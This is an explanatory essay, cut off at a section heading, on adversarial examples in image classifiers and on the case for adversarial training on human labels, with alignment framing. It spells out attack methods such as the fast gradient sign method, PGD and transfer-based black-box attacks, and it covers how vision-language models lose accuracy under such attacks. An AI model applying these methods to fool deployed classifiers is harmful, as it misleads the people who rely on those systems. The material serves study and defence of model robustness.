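# Adversarial training against changes humans cannot see, and the case for learning from human labels

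## How a change too small to see can fool an image classifier

An adversarial example is an input made or chosen to cause a model to err, usually a photograph with slightly altered pixels. People see no change, but an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, puts the photograph in a different category, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied such images in neural networks since 2013, partly as a security problem and partly because the errors suggest that a classifier with excellent test scores may depend on something other than what people see. The main defence, adversarial training, adds altered images to the training data with the labels that humans still give them.

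Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are still far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work. Models that answer questions about pictures are also vulnerable. In the tests reported in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), the open model LLaVA lost up to 36 percentage points of accuracy as the changes to its images grew, and Llama 3.2 Vision lost about 10.

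### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and airplanes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, each has 150,528 numbers. Much early work used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 grey values per image. Ordinary image files store 256 levels per value, and researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart.

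The network combines these numbers in successive layers, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It then produces a score for each class, converts the scores to probabilities, and answers with the most probable class. The loss, written L, measures how bad that answer is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

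Training uses the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes with one for each weight. Each slope gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases, and training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that an attacker can use the same mathematics. The attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, written ∇L, which gives one slope for each of the 3,072 or 150,528 input values. Changing the pixels in the direction that raises the loss makes the classifier's answer worse.

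### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran a search of this kind in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which introduced the term "adversarial examples". For each image, they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimisation method, to look for the smallest change that would make a network assign a wrong label of their choosing. They altered a set of pictures so that AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled them all "ostrich", though the pictures looked unchanged to a human viewer. Random noise of similar size had little effect, so the errors depended on the direction of the changes and not just their size.

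They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others. The second network's error rate on these images ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. The effect was weaker but still present when the two networks had trained on entirely separate sets of images, so the errors cannot all be accidents of one training run. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published gradient-based attacks earlier the same year, as Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*.

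### How large a change counts as small

To compare attacks, researchers fix a limit in advance. The perturbation, written δ, is the list of changes that the attacker adds to the image x, and the perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest δ that the rules permit. Two ways of measuring size dominate the literature:

- Under the ℓ∞ rule, no single pixel value may move by more than ε. All of them may move that far at once.
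- Under the ℓ2 rule, the attacker squares every change, adds up the squares and takes the square root, and the result may not exceed ε. A large change to a few values uses up the same budget as a tiny change to all of them.

The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An attacker may therefore change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight of its 255 steps, about 3% of the full range, and each value in an ImageNet image by up to half that. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker could spread this evenly over the image's 3,072 values, changing each by a little over two steps, or change a single value by half its range.

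Goodfellow prefers the ℓ∞ rule for images and uses MNIST digits to explain why. In his example, uniform random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a handwritten 4 an ℓ2 distance of 4.8, but the image is still clearly a 4. He also found a 4 and a 9 with an ℓ2 distance of only 2.83 between them. An ℓ2 limit large enough to allow the harmless noise would therefore also allow some changes that turn one digit into another. The ℓ∞ measure correctly ranks the noise as the smaller change, at 0.3, compared with 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits he found (he left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s). An ℓ∞ limit prevents an attacker from erasing or drawing a stroke by concentrating the whole change on a few pixels.

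The budget also lets researchers copy each altered image's label from the original instead of asking people to look at every one, which is slow and expensive. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopts budgets that the field chose so that every image within them should keep its true label. This is called the label-preservation assumption. Goodfellow would make ε as large as possible without changing the class, even if people could see the change, because a larger budget tests the model on more of the inputs it might meet.

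### Measuring accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly both in the original and in every altered version within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where theirs failed.

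Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can differ greatly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended models, includes one ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network for comparison. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0.0% under AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that the leaderboard uses as its standard test.

In these tests, called white-box, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and so can compute the gradient. In a black-box test the attacker lacks the weights, but some studies still let the attacker send images to the model and read its answers. Black-box attacks are possible because altered images can transfer between models. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradient to alter images, and submits them to the target. Images that fool several substitutes at once are more likely to fool the target too.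 Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which images built against four ImageNet networks left a fifth with an accuracy between 0% and 6%. Those changes were fairly large, however, averaging about 17 of the 255 steps by root mean square.

Attackers also differ in what they want. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose. For example, an intruder at a face-recognition gate must be mistaken for somebody who has permission to enter.

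### The linear explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable to these small changes because they behave too much like linear models. Researchers had earlier attributed the vulnerability to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting.

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products:

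score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Adding a perturbation δ shifts the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Under the ℓ∞ rule, the attacker may choose any δᵢ between −ε and ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every nonzero term is then positive, and if the weights have average absolute value m, the total shift is ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows in proportion to the number of input values n, even though no value changes by more than ε.

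With the dimensions of CIFAR-10 the sum looks like this. Take 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314. When the attacker chooses every sign against the model, the score shifts by

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96.

Now let a coin toss decide each sign. About half the terms push up and half push down, and they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

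√3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.017.

Each pixel value moves by the same amount in both cases, but the chosen signs change the score about 55 times as much as random signs typically do. Suppose the model answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative, and converts the score to a probability with the usual logistic function. It gives a picture with a score of 0.48 a probability of about 62% of being a cat. Typical random noise keeps that probability between 61% and 62%. The chosen perturbation changes the score to −0.48, so the model now gives "dog" a probability of about 62%. With 150,528 inputs, as on ImageNet, the chosen signs change the score about 388 times as much as random signs typically do.

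### One step along the gradient

Deep networks are not linear, but many of their common components are, at least in pieces, because designers want networks that are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as approximately linear in the neighbourhood of a given image. The gradient ∇L then plays the part that the weights played above, and the best perturbation under the ℓ∞ rule follows at once. They named the result the fast gradient sign method:

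x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and works backwards to find the slope of the loss for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, because the ℓ∞ limit allows every value to change by the full amount, however steep its slope. The attack needs one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas the 2013 search needed a long optimisation for each image. It is exact for a linear classifier, meaning that no perturbation within the limit does more damage, but only approximate for a deep network. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps of the same kind.

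Goodfellow and colleagues' demonstration on a photograph of a panda became the standard illustration. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The perturbation by itself looks like coloured static, and the network labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. They added it to the photograph with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet rescales the pixels. The result still looks like the same panda, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

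The method also worked across whole test sets. A logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of them wrong after the attack. A deeper digit classifier, a maxout network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Both results used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range, so anyone can see the changes. Goodfellow and colleagues defend changes this large by arguing that MNIST pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the digits without difficulty. The experiments show that the attack can defeat a classifier while the label stays clear to a human, but the panda is better evidence for changes that nobody can see.

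A recent theorem supports the idea that one step can be enough. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies two-class convolutional networks, the type long standard for images, with random weights and no training. It proves that, for a fixed input, a single gradient step flips the network's answer with a probability of at least 95%. For typical inputs, the step need only be on the order of the input's ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of input values. The argument resembles the linear one. The network's output is modest in size, its gradient is not small, and the gradient hardly changes over such a short distance, so a small step carries the output past zero. The theorem shows that an architecture can be fragile before training, but the proof requires a fixed number of layers and smooth components, and it does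 not cover trained networks.

The linear account also offers a reason for transfer. If the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, and if different networks trained on one task come to resemble the same linear classifier, a direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in the rest. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with digits altered to fool the maxout network. When a simple linear classifier (softmax regression) also erred, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear and gives confident answers only near stored reference points, chose the same wrong digit in 54.3% of the cases where it also erred. The gap fits their hypothesis, though they concede that the hypothesis does not explain every mistake that models share.

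Their explanation is one of several. Others attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the position of the boundaries between classes, patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse, or networks that pack more features into a layer than its dimensions can keep separate. The origin of adversarial examples is still an open question, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) acknowledges.

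## The argument that a model which disagrees with humans uses the wrong information

When a classifier labels a panda as a gibbon, many researchers conclude that it was using the wrong information all along, even when it labelled ordinary pandas correctly. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 post by Zack M. Davis, considers what this would mean for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Developers may believe they have taught a machine to recognise birds when it has learned a set of images that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds.

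Written out in full, for an image x and a small perturbation δ, the argument has six steps:

1. Humans give x and x + δ the same label.
2. For this task, the human label is the correct one.
3. So nothing in δ bears on the correct label.
4. Adding δ changes the model's answer.
5. So the model relies on information that should not decide the label.
6. So developers should train the model on x + δ with the human label.

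Steps 1 and 4 are observations, while the other four steps need an argument. Anyone who has the model can check step 4 by running the model on both images. Step 1 needs human viewers, because a program can search for images that raise the loss but cannot check whether they still look normal to people. Researchers usually skip this check and rely on the label-preservation assumption, which is false for some images.

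### When the human label is the truth

Step 2 holds where human judgement defines the task. Suppose a classifier has to name the household object in a photograph x. Mugs are the things that people call mugs, so if everyone sees a mug in both x and x + δ, no other fact could make "vase" the right answer for either image.

In a biopsy, by contrast, whether the tissue is cancerous does not depend on what the pathologist thinks. She may give two slides the same label and be wrong about one. A faint pattern in the stain that no pathologist has learned to notice could be real evidence of disease, and a model that used it would sometimes disagree with her and be right. Training the model to give her answer whether or not the pattern is present would teach it to ignore that evidence.

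An attacker who edits the image file does not change the patient, so the altered slide should still get the diagnosis that was true of the original. This follows from how the image was made, not from the pathologist's opinion of it.

### Useful evidence that people ignore

Even for mugs, step 3 is ambiguous. If people define the label and see no difference, adding δ cannot change the correct label, but the pattern in δ could still be useful evidence about that label.

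*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's laboratory that shows the difference. The laboratory had made microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart with very high accuracy. It was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day. Within that collection, the bubbles were excellent evidence of the kind of bug, even though adding a bubble to a slide does not turn one bug into another.

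People can see bubbles, but the same could be true of patterns they cannot see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argue that it is, so they conclude in *Discussion and Author Responses* that patching "bugs" in a model will not be enough to remove its vulnerability.

So the "should" in step 5 depends on what the classifier is for. Bubbles are good enough for slides from the same batch, but they are useless for slides made next month and dangerous if somebody can add bubbles on purpose. A developer who wants the classifier to work in those conditions has a reason to remove its dependence on bubbles. That reason comes from the intended use, and disagreement with humans is only a sign that the classifier may have such a dependence.

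Step 5 also assumes that a change in the answer shows that the model uses information, which can be false. Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer between models and from which a new model could learn nothing useful about the classes. He calls them "bugs", meaning flaws of one classifier that reflect nothing in the data. Here the model is sensitive to δ, but not because it has learned a pattern that predicts the label.

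A model may also give legitimate evidence too much weight. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, raised this in a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. He wrote that a sensible classifier would become less sure when an image's fine detail suggests one class and its overall shape another, but that the networks he had in mind give a confident answer. He also thought they put too much emphasis on fine detail. Another commenter replied that this emphasis had not persisted in larger models and seemed specific to convolutional networks.

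### Other ways to remove the dependence

Even if the model does rely on something it should not, the first five steps give no reason to prefer the remedy recommended in step 6 over the alternatives.

Better data might be enough to fix this problem. If Dietterich's laboratory had made slides of every kind of bug on every day, the bubbles would not have predicted the answer. A system could also request the data it lacks. Taylor and colleagues describe learners that keep every rule consistent with their training examples, answer only when all the rules agree, and otherwise ask a human. If one rule sorted bugs by their bodies and another by the bubbles, the learner would ask about a slide on which the two rules disagreed. In 2016, however, efficient versions of this method existed only for simple families of rules, which did not include neural networks.

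A different architecture might help too. In 2024, Stanislav Fort co-wrote a proposal for a classifier that combines the answers of its intermediate layers over several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. It appeared robust without any adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used attacks tailored to this design to cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Other designs may still work, but a developer who wants to skip step 6 needs one that stays robust under attacks tailored to it.

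Some developers may be able to skip adversarial training for their own task if somebody else has already trained a robust network. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) transferred robustness from an existing network to a new task while training only on natural images. When the new task had little data, this could give better robust and clean accuracy than adversarial training on that task.

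Step 6 does have the practical advantage that nobody needs to know what the wrong information is. The slide-makers had to notice the bubbles before they could do anything about them. In adversarial training, the attack finds a change that affects the model's output, and the old label supplies the correction.

### Conservative concepts

Alignment writers took an interest in this because they worried about a related failure. An AI system that learns a goal from examples may find something that fits the learned rule perfectly but is not at all what people wanted. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, illustrates the problem with numbers. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "All odd numbers between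 3 and 19" also fits and stays closer to the examples, and "all primes between 3 and 19" is narrower still. A conservative concept is a simple rule that includes as few things as possible.

One commenter on the article suggested that classifiers trained on adversarial examples may be finding more conservative concepts, and cited Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 paper. That paper reported that adversarial training made a network's weights more localised and easier to interpret.

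The suggestion is partly right. An ordinary classifier's "cat" category includes slightly perturbed photographs of dogs, and adversarial training removes them. But it also adds to the category, since it trains the model to label everything within the budget around each cat photograph as a cat. It has no direct bearing on inputs far from every training image, which are the concern of the Arbital article. The article's example is an AI that learns to value smiling faces and fills the world with tiny molecular smileys, which lie outside a budget of 8/255 around any photograph of a person.

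The article also uses the example of requesting a burrito that is safe to eat. A poisoned burrito and a wholesome one can produce identical images, so a human label based on the picture has the same weakness as in the biopsy case. Arbital therefore argues for drawing the boundary around the things that cause the images.

Taylor and colleagues considered adversarial training as a route to conservative concepts and found it insufficient. In their example, developers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to make a screwdriver. If it produces whatever its classifier rates most highly, it may make an extremely small one, because few strange objects in the training data were labelled "not a screwdriver". Training on strange objects requires correct labels, which people may find hard to give. Even after developers add many correctly labelled adversarial examples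 to the training data, many models still misclassify new ones. Taylor and colleagues also considered letting one network produce objects while another tries to tell them from real examples.

The labelling objection is weak for small perturbations, because an altered image of a frog that looks exactly like the original is easy to label. It matters more as the search moves away from existing images, where there is no original label to copy and people may disagree about what they see. The complaint that more adversarial examples always remain also applies to small perturbations, and it became the main criticism of the method.

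### The charge that adversarial training only patches errors

In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), Fort argues that adversarial training removes wrong classifications one by one, which he considers hopeless for realistic images because there are too many mistakes to list. Wei Dai had the same impression, that adversarial training was "merely patching symptoms", such as reliance on particular features, and did not fix the underlying problem.

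The claim about numbers comes from an earlier experiment. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, looked for one perturbation that would change many images at once, each to its own randomly chosen class. Against an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, a single perturbation succeeded on batches of about 160 images. Suppose that the regions belonging to different classes are scattered independently around each image. A perturbation that lands in some confident region around every image then hits all n chosen targets with a probability of (1/1,000)ⁿ, so for one such perturbation to exist there must be roughly

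N ≈ 1,000ⁿ

regions around each image. With n = 100, that makes 10³⁰⁰.

No training run could cover so many regions. A run that passes 100 times over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, altering each image every time, produces five million altered images. If each altered image corrected the model only in its own region, the run would leave almost all of the regions uncorrected.

But the estimate supports the charge less than it seems to. It depends on a toy model of how the regions are arranged. The perturbations were larger than the usual limit of 8/255, so the estimate does not count errors within that limit. It also does not count the errors that remain after adversarial training, because the classifier had only ordinary training. Most importantly, the number of regions equals the number of repairs needed only if repairing one region does not also repair others.

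### How one correction changes other answers

They do spread in a linear classifier, and the algebra is short. Let y be the correct label, written as +1 or −1, let p be the probability the model gives to that label on the altered image, and let η be the size of the training step. The worst perturbation under the ℓ∞ rule is then δ = −ε·y·sign(w). One step of training on x + δ with the human label changes the weights w by

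η(1 − p)·y·(x + δ) = η(1 − p)·y·x − η(1 − p)·ε·sign(w).

The part containing x is what the model learns from the picture itself. The part containing sign(w) comes from the perturbation, and it pushes every nonzero weight towards zero, whatever the picture shows. Smaller weights limit the shift an attacker can cause on any image, so this part of the update makes the model harder to fool on pictures it has never seen. In the earlier example of a cat picture and 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the attack cut the probability of "cat" to about 38%. A step with η = 0.01 would then shrink each weight by about 2% through this part alone.

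Deep networks offer no such guarantee, because their gradient with respect to the pixels differs from one image to the next. Researchers have to measure how far a correction spreads, and Fort had helped to do so before he made his charge. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for two different examples, g₁ and g₂. A small training step on example 1 changes the loss on example 2 by approximately

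ΔL₂ ≈ −η·(g₁·g₂),

where g₁·g₂ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the sum is positive and the lesson from example 1 also improves the answer on example 2. With two weights, g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (1, 1), the sum is 3, so a step of 0.01 lowers the loss on example 2 by about 0.03. If g₂ is (1, −3), the sum is −1 and the same step makes example 2 slightly worse.

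In their image experiments, improving the network on one example at first helped only other examples of the same class. Later in training it began to help other classes too, and in a network trained on CIFAR-100 it helped related classes more than unrelated ones. When the network began to overfit, the benefit faded towards zero both within and across classes. A correction at that stage is a patch that fixes little beyond its own example, so the charge may be true of a network late in training but false earlier.

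Other work also finds that the effect depends on similarity. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) calls a classifier locally elastic if a training step on one input changes its predictions on similar inputs much more than on dissimilar ones. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) found this pattern in many common training setups, from very early in training. This supports both sides, because a correction affects more than its own example but may have little effect on dissimilar ones.

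These measurements used ordinary examples. To settle the dispute, researchers need to know how training on some altered images affects performance on others, ideally of a quite different kind. If adversarial training only fixes errors on the kinds of images used in training, a model trained on altered cats should be as easy to fool with altered trucks as a model with no defence. If it teaches something general, the model should do about as well on altered trucks as one trained on altered images of everything.

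Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) ran this test on CIFAR-10 in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*. They trained networks on all ten classes but altered the images of only one, using an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They then measured robust accuracy on each class with AutoAttack.

| Classes altered in training | Robust accuracy on cats | On cars | On trucks | Average over classes never altered |
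|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Cars only | 3% | 94% | 35% | 17.1% |
| Cats only | 50% | 61% | 53% | 37.8% |
| All ten | 41% | 85% | 81% | none left out |

These results rule out pure patching. A network trained on altered cats could have met its training goal by answering "cat" whenever it detected a perturbation, but it would then have misclassified every altered truck. Instead it classified 53% of trucks correctly under attack, without having trained on any altered trucks. The transfer to other classes was still far from complete. Full adversarial training gave the nine classes other than cats an average robust accuracy of about 72%, and altering only cats achieved a little over half of that. Altering only cars barely improved robust accuracy on cats.

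Adversarial training on cats helped trucks more than training on cars did, so robustness did not simply depend on resemblance, although the work on local elasticity might suggest it would. Losch and colleagues found that training on classes that are hard to classify generally made other classes more robust than training on easy ones did, though this advantage shrank on larger datasets. Altering half of the training images nearly matched full adversarial training, even on 200 ImageNet classes. That is further evidence against one-by-one repair, but it is weaker than the single-class test if the altered half includes every class.

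All of these tests put the same kind of limit on the attacker's changes in training and in testing. A network might learn to resist small ℓ2 changes in general but not other alterations, which would still be patching on a larger scale. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) therefore recommends testing a model on many types and sizes of perturbation.

A further test is whether the remaining errors disappear as models and datasets grow. In a 2018 exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that training by gradient descent would keep leaving "squiggles" for a powerful intelligence to find, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that classifying every small variation of an image correctly probably takes a larger network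 and more data than classifying most of them, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. If Christiano is right, robust accuracy under new attacks should keep rising with scale. A plateau well below clean accuracy, however much data and capacity developers add, would favour Yudkowsky and Fort.

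## Experiments on what information the invisible changes carry

When a tiny alteration changes a classifier's answer, the classifier may be reacting to something meaningless, or it may be using a pattern that predicts the label but that people cannot see. Under the six-step argument for training on human labels, the information is wrong in either case. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to distinguish the two possibilities and concluded that standard image collections contain many predictive patterns that people cannot see.

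### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. For a task with two classes they write the label y as +1 or −1, and they rescale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Three definitions follow:

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the label.
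- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst δ within the budget for every image, replacing f(x) with f(x + δ).
- A useful, non-robust feature matches the label on ordinary images, but the attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

Suppose every cat picture contains a faint grid that changes alternate pixels by two of the 255 steps, and every dog picture contains the reverse grid. A feature that measures the grid, scaled to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, has a usefulness of 1. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can add a reversed grid four times as strong, which moves the feature from +1 to −3 on a cat. Suppose also that cat pictures are 40 steps lighter than average in the centre and dog pictures 40 steps darker, but that one picture in ten has the opposite pattern. A feature that measures this brightness, scaled the same way,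 has a usefulness of 0.8, and the attacker can reduce it by at most 8/40, to 0.6. Ordinary training uses only unaltered pictures, so it favours the grid.

### A training set rebuilt from a robust model

If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them should let ordinary training produce a more robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues could not edit features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network to build new images. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they took an unrelated training image and altered it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the network's last layer before the output. They gave the new image x's label. It resembles x in the features that network uses, while the rest comes from an image unrelated to the label.

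As a control, the researchers also rebuilt the images using an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set of images, without adversarial training, and tested them on the original test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
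| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy from about 4% to 48% at the smaller budget. The improvement is much smaller under ℓ∞ attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, report that a classifier trained on such rebuilt images had 12.37% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the filter leaves some non-robust features in the rebuilt images, which would explain the gap.

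### Wrong labels that teach the right answers

The better-known experiment isolates the invisible patterns instead of removing them. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image. In the random-label version, chance decides. In the shifted-label version, the target is always the next class in the list, so birds become cats and cats become deer.
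3. Alter the image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until the classifier gives the target class, and label the image with that class.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

The images in the new training set look unchanged to a person, but their labels look wrong. Classifiers trained on it still reached a test accuracy of 63.3% in the random-label version and 43.7% in the shifted-label version. Guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

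The shifted-label result is the more informative of the two. A classifier that learned only what people see in these images would learn to call cats "deer", and would get almost every test image wrong. To call an unaltered cat "cat", it must have learned something from the training images labelled "cat", which were all pictures of birds. Only the perturbation connects those birds with real cats, so it must contain a pattern that also occurs in ordinary photographs of cats and predicts their label. If the attack had exploited only a quirk of the original network, learning that quirk would not have helped the new classifier on natural images.

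Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the new classifier gave the shifted answer, the answer it would learn from the visible object. It did so on 16.2% of test images, far less often than it gave the true answer. When they built the dataset the same way but with perturbations from a robust network, the new classifier gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time and the true answer 5.8% of the time.

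Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, investigated a loophole in the random-label version. Suppose a visible feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. Random labels make the feature useless, but pushing each image towards its assigned label makes the feature slightly higher, on average, in images labelled "cat" than in those labelled "dog". A new classifier can learn from that difference. Goh attributes at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88% to this leakage. The shifted-label version closes the loophole because a cat labelled as the next class still has a value of 0.9 on this feature, so a classifier that learns from the feature would mislabel real cats.

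In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on a completely mislabelled set of unaltered images, and it too did well on the original test set. He therefore offered another explanation of the perturbation experiment, as a special case of learning from a model's errors. If a fairly accurate model calls a horse on grass a frog, for example, a new model can still learn from that mistake that green backgrounds suggest frogs. *Discussion and Author Responses* accepts the comparison but denies that it is a rival explanation, because a new model can learn from the old one's mistakes only if the old one used features that are good for classification. Wallace's result does show that success with wrong labels is not enough to prove that the useful features are invisible. That conclusion also depends on the small perturbation budget and the shifted labels.

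The experiment also suggests that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks pick up the same invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images, which they had made with a design called ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

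Other adversarial examples contain no such pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made his non-transferable examples by minimising the sum of two losses:

L(f, x + δ, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x + δ, true label).

Here f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are ten other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten predicting the right one. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these changes fooled f 98.6% of the time but made a freshly trained network give the target class only 0.8% of the time. For standard projected gradient descent (PGD), the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

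He then repeated the shifted-label experiment. With his perturbations, the new classifier scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned from the visible objects. With standard PGD, it scored 23.7% and 40.4%. It still learned something from the invisible patterns, but in this setup the visible objects had more influence. Whether a network relies more on the invisible patterns than on the visible objects therefore depends on details such as the type and size of the perturbation.

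Nakkiran also built a task whose data, he argues, have no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 then altered its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

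He also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a function that matches it on all the data but behaves erratically just outside the data, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. This is a fair criticism of the formalism, but the shifted-label result does not depend on it. An attack on such an artificial function would change only its behaviour outside the data, which would teach a new classifier nothing about natural images.

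*Discussion and Author Responses* concedes that some adversarial examples are bugs, which raises the practical question of how common each kind is. Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of each attacked network and measured how much an alteration changed the copies' average output, relative to the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. If the copies' output barely changes, the alteration exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network. Weak attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network often exploited such flaws, while stronger ones mostly changed patterns that the copies also used. Adversarially trained networks were well protected against attacks that exploit such flaws, and changing the shared patterns took alterations of about 32/255, four times the usual limit.

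A separate check supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated, flipped or recoloured the altered images, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary PGD images kept their false label 95% of the time, but about 86% of images made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label.

### Whether the patterns help with anything but labels

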